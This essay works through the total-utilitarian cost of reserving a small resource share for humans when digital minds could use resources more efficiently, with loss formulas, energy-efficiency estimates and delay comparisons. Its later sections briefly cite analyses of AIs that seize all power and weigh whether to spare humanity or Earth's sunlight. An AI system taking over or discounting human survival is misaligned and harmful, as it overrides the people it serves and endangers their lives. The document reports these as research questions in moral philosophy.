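# What a small resource reserve for humans costs by total utilitarian standards

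## What is the proposal, and what does total utilitarianism say about it?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter for its own sake. If such minds one day exist, someone will have to decide how they and humans share the world's resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered giving digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. They claimed that for a total utilitarian, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. The paper appeared in 2021 as a chapter of *Rethinking Moral Status*.

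### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it, measured from a zero point where the life is neither good nor bad.

Suppose a world holds four people, each with a welfare of 10, for a total of 40. In a second world, the same four people have a welfare of 9 each, and two more people have a welfare of 5 each, for a total of 46. By total utilitarian standards, the second world is better, because a new life with positive welfare adds to the sum just as an improvement to an existing life does. It is better even though the original four people are worse off, the average has dropped from 10 to below 8, and the two new people have lower welfare than anyone in the first world.

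Now let the two newcomers be digital minds. If each still has a welfare of 5, the total is still 46 and the second world is still better. The sum has no column for the kind of being whose welfare it is. (Shulman and Bostrom also defend a principle that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whatever material they run on. A total utilitarian needs only the thinner idea that equal amounts of welfare count equally.)

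Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences, and 70% that machine learning systems such as language models could. Their median probability that nobody ever creates a digital mind was 20%. These are opinions, and there is no agreed test for whether a computer is conscious, so the proposal is best read as conditional on digital minds existing and having good lives.

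To a total utilitarian, energy, land and hardware matter only through the welfare somebody gets out of them, so each unit should go to whoever turns it into the most welfare. Present owners and the species that built the hardware have no prior claim, except so far as honouring such claims raises total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, or 120 months of life in total. If the lives are equally good month for month, the digital minds get 120 times as much welfare from the same energy, and a total utilitarian would give the energy to them.

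### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a super-beneficiary. They distinguish it from a super-patient, a being with higher moral status than humans, whose interests would count for more than a human's even when they were no stronger. Total utilitarianism does not weight welfare by moral status, so only the concept of a super-beneficiary is relevant to it.

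The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a creature that gains far more from each sacrifice people make for it than they lose, and objected that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit replied a decade later that a single life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, but that a very large population gives the same result without that difficulty. An early draft by Shulman and Bostrom used the term "utility monsters" for digital minds, but they later dropped it as pejorative.

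They list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some, such as the possibility of pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce, depend on a particular theory of welfare, but three depend much less on such theories.

The most direct advantage of digital minds is a low cost of living. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity, and it can live among virtual goods, which tend to be cheaper than houses and transport. It does not fall ill or age, and pollution does not harm it. Shulman and Bostrom expect a year of good life to cost far less for a digital mind than for a human. They offer little evidence for this beyond the long decline in hardware prices, as the commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* raised a more cautious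 working assumption, that digital minds will start out about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness and improve from there.

Digital minds could also run fast. Processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a humanlike digital mind could think at least thousands of times faster than a person. They count welfare by subjective time, so a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year has a thousand years' worth of welfare. If welfare depended on calendar time instead, a possibility also included in the survey, speed would add nothing. Doubling the speed takes roughly double the hardware, and each further increase costs more once the technology nears its limits. Speed therefore doesn't by itself raise the welfare that a unit of hardware yields, but it lets one individual keep turning extra wealth into extra life long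 after a human would run out of useful things to buy.

The remaining route is copying. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so once one digital mind exists, the population can grow until hardware or some other constraint stops it, and each copy starts out as an adult. The same commentary objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claim that digital minds will be numerous with the claim that they will be efficient. A large population may produce most of the world's welfare while using resources no more efficiently than humans do. The objection is sound as far as their definition goes, since having many copies doesn't make a mind a super-beneficiary. Copying still matters to a total utilitarian because it keeps returns from falling. More wealth does very little for a human who already has plenty, but a thousandth computer can run a thousandth mind whose life is as good as the first's.

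The case for super-beneficiaries is speculative, and the size of their advantage is even more so. But the size hardly affects how a total utilitarian ranks the outcomes. If digital minds get even slightly more welfare than humans from every unit of resources, a total utilitarian prefers to give them every unit.

### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The table gives the split in each and their assessment of it.

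| Option | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best from an ordinary human perspective |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best from a total utilitarian perspective |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian; perhaps 90% or more as desirable as A for an ordinary human |

They recommend making C more likely at the expense of both A and B, partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality and partly as a bargain that both sides could accept. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats the options and both claims almost word for word, in a list of propositions offered "very tentatively". The figure of 0.01% looks more like an illustration than a calculated optimum. The same list includes several possible minimum shares for humanity, with a stronger case for the smaller ones. One is a quadrillionth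 of all accessible resources for each person, or 0.0008% of the total for eight billion people. Another, with weaker support, is something like 10% for existing humanity as a whole.

The 99.99% figure for total utilitarians follows from arithmetic if welfare rises in proportion to resources. The claim about the ordinary human view has much weaker support. Shulman and Bostrom write only that C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, and the reason they give is that digital minds would create wealth many orders of magnitude beyond what exists today. If total wealth grew a millionfold, a 0.01% share would be a hundred times all of today's wealth, so humans could plausibly be very rich under C. But that does not explain why having ten thousand times more under A would add so little value.

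The missing step is presumably diminishing returns, meaning that past some high standard of living, further resources do little for a person. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* offers this guess and adds that "the argument is not spelled out". Economists often suppose that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare. On that assumption, moving from A to C takes humans down four such steps. For four steps to be only a tenth of their welfare in A, A would have to be forty steps above zero welfare, so humans would need 10 to the power of 40 times the resources that bring them to zero. The 90% claim therefore needs either vast resources or returns that diminish faster than this, perhaps with welfare approaching a ceiling.

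A ceiling is not absurd, because much of what Bostrom and Shulman hope advanced technology could give people, such as perfect health and very long life, would probably take up a tiny part of a civilisation's wealth. But they also mention humans who upload their minds and then think orders of magnitude faster, a benefit with no obvious limit, since more hardware would allow more of it. In his earlier paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom allowed that people in a wealthy future might invent new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high welfare. How C compares with A also depends on what "an ordinary human perspective" includes. Someone who wants a long, rich life for the people now alive may find C nearly as good as A, while someone who wants human descendants to fill the galaxies loses almost everything under C.

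Option A is also underspecified. If its economy still runs on digital workers, humans get all of a huge total under A and a small share of it under C. If A means a world without digital minds, total wealth is much smaller, and humans might be better off with their small share under C than with everything under A.

### Ranked below, yet nearly as good

Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we ought to hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally ..." This assumes perfect compliance, meaning that everyone does what the theory requires, so no resources are wasted in conflict. It also excepts humans whose work raises the welfare of others by more than their upkeep reduces it. The conclusion does not require that super-beneficiaries already exist. For a total utilitarian, who counts new lives in full,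 creating super-beneficiaries is itself a very great good. Shulman and Bostrom note that many who value new lives would regard a failure to create them as an existential catastrophe, a drastic and permanent loss of the future's value.

They do not endorse the transfer, and they note that many ethical theories forbid it or at least do not require it. Total utilitarianism as defined above only ranks outcomes. To get from "B is better than C" to "we ought to bring about B", we have to add that people must always choose the best available outcome.

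Given that digital minds produce more welfare than humans from every unit of resources, B contains more welfare than C, so a total utilitarian must judge C worse. The shortfall comes from the share reserved for humans, which is also what makes C acceptable to them. Yet Shulman and Bostrom present C as a policy that could almost entirely satisfy a total utilitarian.

They call C "approximately 99.99% as good as the most preferred option (B)", so B still ranks first. They say that compromise policies could "do extremely well by both standards", and that a future with both super-beneficiaries and a flourishing humanity could "score very high" on both an impersonal and a human-centred standard. The phrase "close to optimal" does not appear in their paper, but it is a fair shorthand for these expressions. They think protecting human property and privileges could be justified as a prudent way to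 respect uncertainty and avoid conflict, but leave open whether a fundamental moral theory would count it as "optimal". In *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a companion to the commentary, others describe the digital minds as "almost as well-off" under the compromise as if they had taken everything.

C can be both worse than B and 99.99% as good as B. It is worse if its total welfare is lower by any amount, so that claim would be just as true if C contained half the welfare of B, or a millionth of it. The 99.99% figure is the ratio between the totals, which depends on how much welfare each side gets from its share.

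## How much total welfare is lost if humans keep a small share?

If welfare rises in proportion to resources, two numbers determine how much welfare is lost to a human reserve. The first is s, the share of all resources that humans keep. The second is r, the relative efficiency of humans, which is the welfare humans get from a unit of resources divided by the welfare digital minds get from the same unit. If r is 0.5, humans get half as much welfare from each unit as digital minds do.

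### The loss formula

Let R be the total stock of resources and w the welfare that digital minds get from each unit. If digital minds have everything, total welfare is wR. If humans keep a share s, digital minds have (1 − s)R left and get w(1 − s)R from it. Humans have sR and get rw from each unit, which adds rwsR. Total welfare is then

wR(1 − s + rs)

This falls short of wR by wRs(1 − r). Dividing the shortfall by wR gives the fractional loss, meaning the part of the best available total that goes missing:

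fractional loss = s(1 − r)

| Human share s | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0 |

The 99.99% that Shulman and Bostrom give for Option C matches the column for r = 0, where the resources reserved for humans produce no welfare. If those humans have good lives, the loss is smaller. Even if digital minds turn out to be a million times better at producing welfare than anyone expected, r only moves closer to 0, and the loss moves closer to s, which is 0.01% here, without exceeding it.

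The total stock R has dropped out as well. A reserve of 0.01% costs the same fraction of the total for a civilisation with one planet as for one with a billion galaxies, although the absolute loss, counted in lives, is vastly larger for the galaxies. (This holds for a reserve that stays a constant share. A fixed patch such as the Earth becomes a smaller share as the total grows.)

The loss exceeds s only if r is negative, meaning that the lives on the reserve are bad on balance. Total utilitarianism counts every life there, including those of animals. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) say that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. If the reserve kept farming animals as people do now, r might be negative.

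For a 0.01% reserve to reduce total welfare by 10%, though, r would have to be −999, meaning each unit of resources on the reserve would produce 999 times as much bad as digital minds could produce good with it. If digital minds are far more efficient than anything biological, no farm could do that. Digital minds that suffer could come closer. Shulman and Bostrom want safeguards against anyone creating such minds, even if the safeguards leave humans somewhat worse off, and they point out that humanity can thrive without suffering digital minds.

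### How much more efficient are digital minds?

In *Astronomical Waste*, which estimates the lives lost for each second that humanity delays settling space, Bostrom (2003) assumed that a civilisation could get 10^42 operations a second of computing power from one star. He took 10^17 operations a second as roughly the most that a human brain performs, which gives 10^25 digital minds per star. For a future without digital minds, he assumed 10^10 people per star. If a year of digital life is as good as a year of human life, a star yields 10^15 times as much welfare when it runs digital minds, so r is 10^−15. The loss from a 0.01% reserve is then almost exactly 0.01%.

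These numbers are very speculative. The 10^42 figure comes from a manuscript about planet-sized computers and assumes molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers did not matter for his argument, only that they were huge. He also chose conservative figures for both populations, which suited his argument but makes them less useful here, because the ratio of two low estimates need not be low.

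The human figure distorts the ratio most. Ten billion people is about one Earth's worth, and they use almost none of their star's light, whereas the computers use nearly all of theirs. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, instead supposed that the Sun's whole output could support as many people per unit of energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth does now, which gives about 2 × 10^19 people. Replacing Bostrom's 10^10 people with this figure cuts the advantage of digital minds from 10^15 to about 500,000.

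Newberry's own estimate for digital minds is based on energy. A computer that turned energy into consciousness as efficiently as a brain does would need about 20 watts per mind. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or about 19 million watts for each of Newberry's biological humans, so the advantage is again close to a million. Newberry suggests that a very cautious reader assume an advantage of a billion, which is odd, since such a reader could easily assume a smaller one.

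Nineteen million watts per person is far more than people use today. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which estimates how much machine thought a civilisation's energy could support, puts humanity's primary energy use in 2024 at about 2 × 10^13 watts, or roughly 2,500 watts per person, not counting the sunlight on their crops. If people in space could live on that, a 20-watt digital mind would have an advantage of only 125, and r would be 0.008.

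On present hardware the advantage disappears. Sharma assumes that AI chips in 2026 perform about 10^12 operations per joule in real use and a brain about 10^16 operations a second. One "brain-equivalent" then needs 10,000 watts, four times what the average person uses, so r is 4. At that value humans use energy more efficiently, and a total utilitarian would give it to them. Sharma treats brain-equivalents as a yardstick and doesn't claim that so much computing would amount to a mind. The result isn't far from the working assumption in *Futures with Digital Minds* that the first digital minds will be about as energy-efficient as humans. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by around 40% a year. At that rate a fourfold gap would close in about four years.

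| Comparison | Digital minds per human on the same resources | r | Loss from a 0.01% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: a star full of computers against 10^10 people | 10^15 | 10^−15 | 0.01% |
| Newberry: 20 watts against 19 million watts | about 10^6 | about 10^−6 | 0.01% |
| 20 watts against today's energy use per person | 125 | 0.008 | 0.0099% |
| Sharma's 2026 chips against today's energy use per person | 0.25 | 4 | none: total welfare rises by 0.03% |

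All of these estimates depend on how much computing a mind needs, which nobody knows. In a worked example, Shiller supposes that 10^18 operations give a digital mind one subjective second. Sharma reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature and uses the middle of it. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which models the brain as hardware, gives between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18, and 6.2 × 10^18 by another method. Researchers are a long way from checking any of these figures against a working emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm with about 300 neurons, can reproduce basic movement but not yet the worm's full range of behaviour. Digital minds would keep their advantage, though, unless these figures were far too low. If each mind needed about 5 × 10^22 operations a second,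 some 8,000 times the highest figure here, Bostrom's star would run only as many minds as the 2 × 10^19 people Newberry thinks the Sun could support.

This uncertainty about r has little effect on the loss. Raising r from 10^−15 to 0.008, almost thirteen orders of magnitude, only lowers the loss from 0.01% to 0.0099%. Whether r is below 1 at all matters more. Shulman and Bostrom are writing about technological maturity, when r looks likely to be well below 1 if digital minds have welfare. Someone dividing up this year's electricity couldn't assume that r is well below 1.

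### What humans do with their share

The estimates of r so far are for humans who go on living as biological humans, but the proposal doesn't require this. If they put a fraction u of their reserve into digital minds as efficient as the others, and their biological lives add almost no welfare by comparison, then r is roughly u and the loss is roughly s(1 − u). If they use 99% of a 0.01% reserve this way, the loss falls to 0.0001%, or one part in a million.

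A 0.01% share of the Sun's output is nearly two billion times the power humanity uses today. Eight billion people could live lavishly on a tiny part of that, so r would depend mainly on how they use the rest. If they leave it idle, r stays near zero. If they have many more biological children, r rises to whatever biological life can achieve. If they create digital minds with good lives, r could approach 1.

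Humans could also upload their minds to computers, and Shulman and Bostrom expect uploads to share at least some of the advantages of digital minds. But an upload that keeps a human mind intact probably won't produce welfare as efficiently as a mind designed to do so. Much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, but as they observe, blind people seem to be just as aware as people with perfect sight. An upload that keeps its visual cortex uses hardware that may do little for its welfare. If half of the hardware were unnecessary in this way, r would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.005%.

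Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect much lower values. They think the welfare produced per unit of resources probably follows a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the others. People who spend their share on whatever they happen to like, digital or not, would then usually get only a small fraction of the possible welfare from it. Their evidence, which is suggestive at best, consists of analogies with wealth and city sizes, and of surveys such as one in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, uploading doesn't shrink the loss much, and 0.01% remains the figure to use for the loss from a reserve of that size.

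### Does twice the resources give twice the welfare?

The loss formula assumes that welfare is proportional to resources. This is false for one person, but a whole civilisation can avoid diminishing returns by copying. Once it knows which arrangement of minds and machines yields the most welfare from one star, it can double that welfare by setting up the same arrangement around a second star of the same kind. It may also find a better way to use the two stars together and get more than twice as much.

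This argument relies on separability, meaning that the value of what happens in one region does not depend on what happens in others. Total utilitarianism is separable because it only adds up welfare. The extra resources must also be as good as the ones already in use. Returns could still diminish if the second star is dimmer, or if some necessary ingredient exists only once.

To see how much hangs on proportionality, let total welfare grow as resources to the power a. With a = 1, doubling the resources doubles the welfare. With a = 2, it quadruples it, and with a = 0.5, it multiplies it by about 1.4. If the humans on the reserve again contribute nothing, the digital minds' share (1 − s) yields (1 − s)^a of the best total, and

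fractional loss = 1 − (1 − s)^a

| Human share s | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 10% | 19% | 65% |

If welfare grows as resources to the power a, reserving a small share s loses about a times s of total welfare. For a 0.01% reserve to lose 10% of all welfare, a would have to be about 1,050, and doubling the resources would then multiply welfare by a number with more than 300 digits. It is hard to think of anything that would behave like that. But with strongly increasing returns, a 10% reserve, which Bostrom and Shulman also raise as a possibility for existing humanity, could lose most of the possible welfare.

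Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views in a similar way, by how the greatest attainable value grows with resources. It grows in proportion on linear views (a = 1), more slowly on sublinear views (a below 1) and faster on superlinear views (a above 1). They consider superlinear views very implausible. They also argue that only linear views are separable at large scales, which is a form of the copying argument. Total utilitarianism, for which value is total welfare, is linear if copying works and large scale brings no special advantage.

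Scale might matter because of how welfare varies with the size of minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger. If it grows more slowly, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare from given resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most welfare for their resources.

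Neither answer is enough to move the exponent a away from 1. Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources has welfare v(c). A civilisation with resources R can build R/c such minds, with a total welfare of R × v(c)/c. It will choose the size at which v(c)/c is highest and build as many minds of that size as its resources allow. With twice the resources it builds twice as many, so total welfare is proportional to resources whether the best size is that of an insect or a planet. The exponent exceeds 1 only if welfare per unit of resources keeps rising with size until a single mind uses everything. If a mind's welfare grew as the square of the resources it used, without limit, a would be 2 and a 0.01% reserve would reduce total welfare by about 0.02%. Such growth seems unlikely on a large scale, because signals take years to travel between stars, so the parts of a mind that spanned several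 stars could barely communicate.

Sharp thresholds could cause a larger loss than any plausible exponent. Suppose the best kind of mind needs exactly a third of all resources and a slightly smaller one is worthless. The world has three such minds with no reserve but only two with a 0.01% reserve, so a third of all welfare is lost. If each mind needs 30% instead, the reserve comes out of the leftover 10% and no welfare is lost. The example requires enormous minds, a sharp threshold and bad luck about where the threshold falls. When minds are small compared with the total, a reserve wastes at most the resources for one mind beyond the reserve itself.

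### Do identical copies count?

Copying keeps welfare proportional to resources only if the copies add welfare. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom say that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or a further instance of the original. Suppose two computers run the same mind through the same thousand happy years. The second computer adds as much welfare as the first if every run counts, but none if only distinct lives count. Total utilitarianism sums welfare over everyone who ever lives, but it doesn't settle who counts as a separate person. Shiller faces the same difficulty in counting digital individuals that their makers can clone or fork, and notes that some earlier estimates avoided it by counting computations. That method in effect counts every run.

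If exact duplicates add nothing, a civilisation would gain nothing by surrounding a second star with duplicates of the minds around the first, but it could easily make the lives differ. Copies diverge as soon as they have different experiences, and a thousand yes-or-no differences are enough for about 10^301 distinct lives. Newberry's highest estimate of the number of digital lives the reachable universe could hold is only 10^54. A rule against exact duplicates would therefore barely reduce total welfare, and a would stay very close to 1.

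A stricter view would also discount lives that are merely similar, because it values diversity for its own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each perfected for wellbeing, could lose almost all its value if diversity matters morally. This view goes beyond total utilitarianism, which counts only the welfare in the lives. In 2003, Bostrom considered a milder version, in which diversity is one component of value and gets harder to add to as the population grows. He thought his conclusion about the scale of the loss would still hold as long as some other significant component kept adding up as the population grew.

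Any such discount reduces the welfare lost to a human reserve. If each further digital life adds less than the one before, the resources that humans keep would otherwise have gone to the least valuable additions, so the loss falls below s, as in the column for a = 0.5. Humans would probably also become more efficient relative to digital minds at turning resources into value, because biological human lives would be among the few that weren't variations on the digital ones.

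## Does it matter which resources humans keep, and how the rest is used?

As long as the lives on a human reserve are good on balance, the share of welfare lost cannot exceed s, the share of all resources that humans keep. But a "small share" could mean the sunlight that falls on the Earth or a tenth of everything within reach, which is more than 10^28 times as much. The 99.99% figure also rests on the assumption that digital minds make good use of whatever they get.

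### Fixed amounts, fixed fractions and shares per person

Suppose humans keep the Earth and its sunlight while digital minds take the rest. The Earth catches a disc of sunlight with area πR², where R is its radius (6,371 kilometres). At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d (about 150 million kilometres), the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share of the Sun's output is therefore πR²/(4πd²) = (R/2d)², or about 4.5 × 10^−10.

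MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* has nearly the same figure. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.) The worry is that AIs would surround the Sun with solar collectors and refuse to leave a gap for Earth, much as a man with $170 billion would refuse a stranger who asked for $77. That is a reason to doubt that humans would get such a reserve, but it doesn't increase the share of sunlight the reserve would use. The share would be larger if the collectors couldn't move out of the Earth's way, because their builders would have to leave a ring open along its whole orbit. That ring would take up R/d of the sphere, or 0.004%.

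The Sun is also a tiny part of what a spacefaring civilisation could use. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving the Earth now could ever reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies with a combined output of 4 × 10^46 watts. The Sun accounts for 10^−20 of that total, and the Earth's sunlight for about 5 × 10^−30. If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach a thousandth as much matter, so these shares would be a thousand times larger but still negligible.

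This kind of reserve is a fixed amount, while Option C sets aside a fixed fraction, so the amount reserved grows with total resources. About two million galaxies make up 0.01% of the affectable universe.

The minimum levels that Bostrom and Shulman list for humanity vary widely in size. They see the strongest case for giving everybody access to "at least a fantastically good life", which they don't quantify. If such a life took a thousand times the energy that the average person uses today, 8.2 billion people would need about 2 × 10^16 watts, or a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Another minimum is a quadrillionth of all resources for each person. That is 0.0008% in total, a twelfth of the share in Option C, but it would give each person as much power as 100,000 Suns. The list also includes 10% for existing humanity, which comes to about two billion galaxies.

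Humans could control 10% of resources without leaving that 10% unused. Ord thinks that biological humans would find journeys between galaxies particularly difficult, and even at the speed of light it would take about 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. Biological humans would therefore probably struggle to live in most of such a reserve, but they could leave it empty, settle it with digital minds or rent it to them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if everyone alive got an equal part of space and could trade little of it, many resources would go to people with no use for them. With free trade, someone who owned 100,000 Suns could rent out nearly all of them and live on the income, so little of the reserve would be wasted.

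A fixed share for each person is harder to keep small, because the number of people can grow. If every newborn child received another quadrillionth of all resources, the human share would reach 100% once there were 10^15 people. That is 17 doublings from today's population, or about 850 years if the population doubled every 50. Such a promise must either cover only people alive on some date or come with limits on births. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with digital minds. If a government paid an equal basic income to humans and to digital minds that could copy themselves quickly, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

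Bostrom and Shulman think it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, since we might benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or building replicas of them. If 100 billion people have ever lived, giving each of them a quadrillionth would take 0.01% of the total, which is also the human share in Option C.

### How much delay is a small share worth?

A reserve might also slow the growth of the digital population. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which suggests a rate at which a total utilitarian could trade delay against other losses. His only stated reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts for years or decades. He presumably reasoned that if a galaxy stays usable for a billion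 years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of that time.

To apply his rate to the reserve, we have to treat a certain loss as equivalent to a risk. A total utilitarian who judges risky choices by expected welfare (the average welfare of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) considers a certain loss of 1% of a good future as bad as an added 1% chance of losing all of it. On that basis, a 0.01% reserve is as bad as a delay of more than 100,000 years.

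Ord's later estimate of the loss from delay is even smaller. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies continually pass beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here. He calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year. At that rate, losing 0.01% would take 500,000 years, five times the minimum implied by Bostrom's rate.

The two estimates measure different losses, so a full account would add them together. Bostrom counted starlight that goes unused, and Ord counted galaxies that become unreachable. If stars were useful for only 10 billion years, each year of delay would waste another 1 part in 10 billion, and 0.01% would correspond to about 330,000 years of delay. But the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and Ord expects most computation to happen more than 150 billion years from now, so the starlight wasted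 in the early years is probably a minor addition. Ord's proportions barely change for travel speeds from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, but they depend on the standard cosmological model, which he notes is not settled science.

| Reserve | Share of the affectable universe | Delay that loses as much, at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 × 10^−30 | less than a trillionth of a second |
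| All the Sun's output | 10^−20 | about 0.002 seconds |
| A quadrillionth each for 8.2 billion people | 0.0008% | about 40,000 years |
| Option C | 0.01% | 500,000 years |
| 10% for existing humanity | 10% | about 500 million years |

All of this assumes, as total utilitarianism does, that a year of good life counts the same whenever it happens. If future welfare were discounted by 1% a year, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the future's value, a hundred times the loss from Option C.

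Because total views are indifferent to time and place, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that whatever influence these views have on the future might mostly affect faraway galaxies in the distant future. Humans do care about where and when, so they could keep the resources that are nearby and available early. Neither side would seem to give up much, but any use of distant resources has to start with nearby ones.

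### What if humans hold most of the early capital?

At the start, the factories, power stations and computers are all on or near the Earth, and humans own them. Suppose humans keep half of this capital, live on what it produces and never add to it. Digital minds get the other half and reinvest everything, so their capital doubles at regular intervals. After one doubling time, they have as much as they would have started with if humans had kept nothing. From then on, the expansion runs as it would have, but one doubling time late.

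If capital doubles every year, the delay is a year and costs about one part in 5 billion. If it doubles every 20 years, which is roughly the recent pace of the world economy, the cost is one part in 250 million. In general, if humans hold a share h of the starting capital and the doubling time is T, then

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − h))

If humans kept 99.99% of the starting capital, the reverse of Option C, the delay would be about 13.3 doubling times, or 266 years at 20 years per doubling. The resulting loss would be almost 2,000 times smaller than the loss from a permanent 0.01% share.

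This result assumes that humans don't reinvest their half of the capital. If they do, it doubles along with the rest and nothing delays the expansion, but humans end up owning half of everything, and the loss could be as high as 50%. Giving humans a claim on growth can therefore cause a far larger loss than giving them a large stock of land and buildings. Shares in the companies that settle space are a claim on a fixed fraction of a growing total, even if they look small at first, whereas a house, a garden and a guaranteed income are a fixed amount.

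The admittedly rough *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers whether AIs that had seized all power would let people live. It estimates that the main cost of keeping people physically alive would be a pause in industrial growth, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. Sparing the Earth's environment as well would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. These estimates agree with Ord's rate, at which five years of delay loses a billionth.

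Growth slows much more if humans control something digital minds need, such as the only launch sites, or hold a legal veto over building anything in space. Digital minds could then not double their capital until humans gave way. Even so, a century-long veto would lose only about 0.000002% of the affectable universe, and a veto would have to last half a million years to lose as much as Option C. A permanent veto would confine civilisation to the Earth and lose nearly everything. An early reserve therefore does serious damage only if it comes with a power to stop growth that nobody can later remove.

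*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives competition as a further exception. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, any one that stopped to protect humans might lose a substantial fraction of its resources to the others. To a total utilitarian, resources that pass from one competitor to another aren't lost, but they may end up with a competitor that gets less welfare out of them, particularly if the race favours those that devote the least to anybody's welfare.

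### How well do digital minds use the rest?

Let q be the welfare that digital minds get from their resources, as a fraction of the most that anyone could get from them. If humans keep a share s of all resources and produce no welfare with it, total welfare is (1 − s) × q times the maximum possible.

| Efficiency q | Value with no reserve | Value with a 0.01% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.99% |
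| 0.99 | 99% | 98.99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 49.995% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 2.9997% |

When q is close to 1, a fall in q of one percentage point loses 100 times as much value as a 0.01% reserve. At Ord's rate, that is as bad as 50 million years of delay. Ord makes a similar comparison, noting that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved what civilisation did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom's figure compares C with B. If digital minds use their resources equally well under both options, C is worth (1 − s) × q and B is worth q, so C is 99.99% as good as B whatever q is. C achieves 99.99% of the best possible future only if q is 1, and the definition of a super-beneficiary doesn't ensure that. A being that gets a thousand times as much welfare from resources as a human is a super-beneficiary, but if the best possible minds would get a million times as much as a human,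 q is only 0.001.

Competition between digital minds is one reason to expect a low q. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if firms keep producing minds until another one earns no more than it costs to run, wages could fall towards what a machine needs to subsist. Subsistence suggests hunger and exhaustion for a human, but a total utilitarian might want a huge population of happy digital minds, each on the cheapest possible hardware. However, competition selects for minds that produce a lot, whether or not they enjoy their lives. Suppose a computer can run 100 minds, and each mind of the most productive sort has a welfare of 2 a year, while each mind of a sort designed to have good lives has a welfare of 10. Firms under enough pressure will run the productive sort, so q is at most 0.2. The loss is then at least 80%, which is 8,000 times the loss from Option C.

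Rapid turnover of minds need not reduce total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing obsolete minds very often and running newer ones on the same hardware. If each new mind is as happy as the one it replaces, the hardware keeps producing the same welfare, however short the individual lives are. It would produce less if death were bad for the one who dies beyond the loss of future life, a possibility they mention.

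Moorhouse and MacAskill have a more general reason for expecting a low q, which is that a future can fail in many independent ways. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future achieves about 3% of the maximum. A future better than three quarters of the others achieves 3.4%, and one better than 99.9% of the others achieves 48%.

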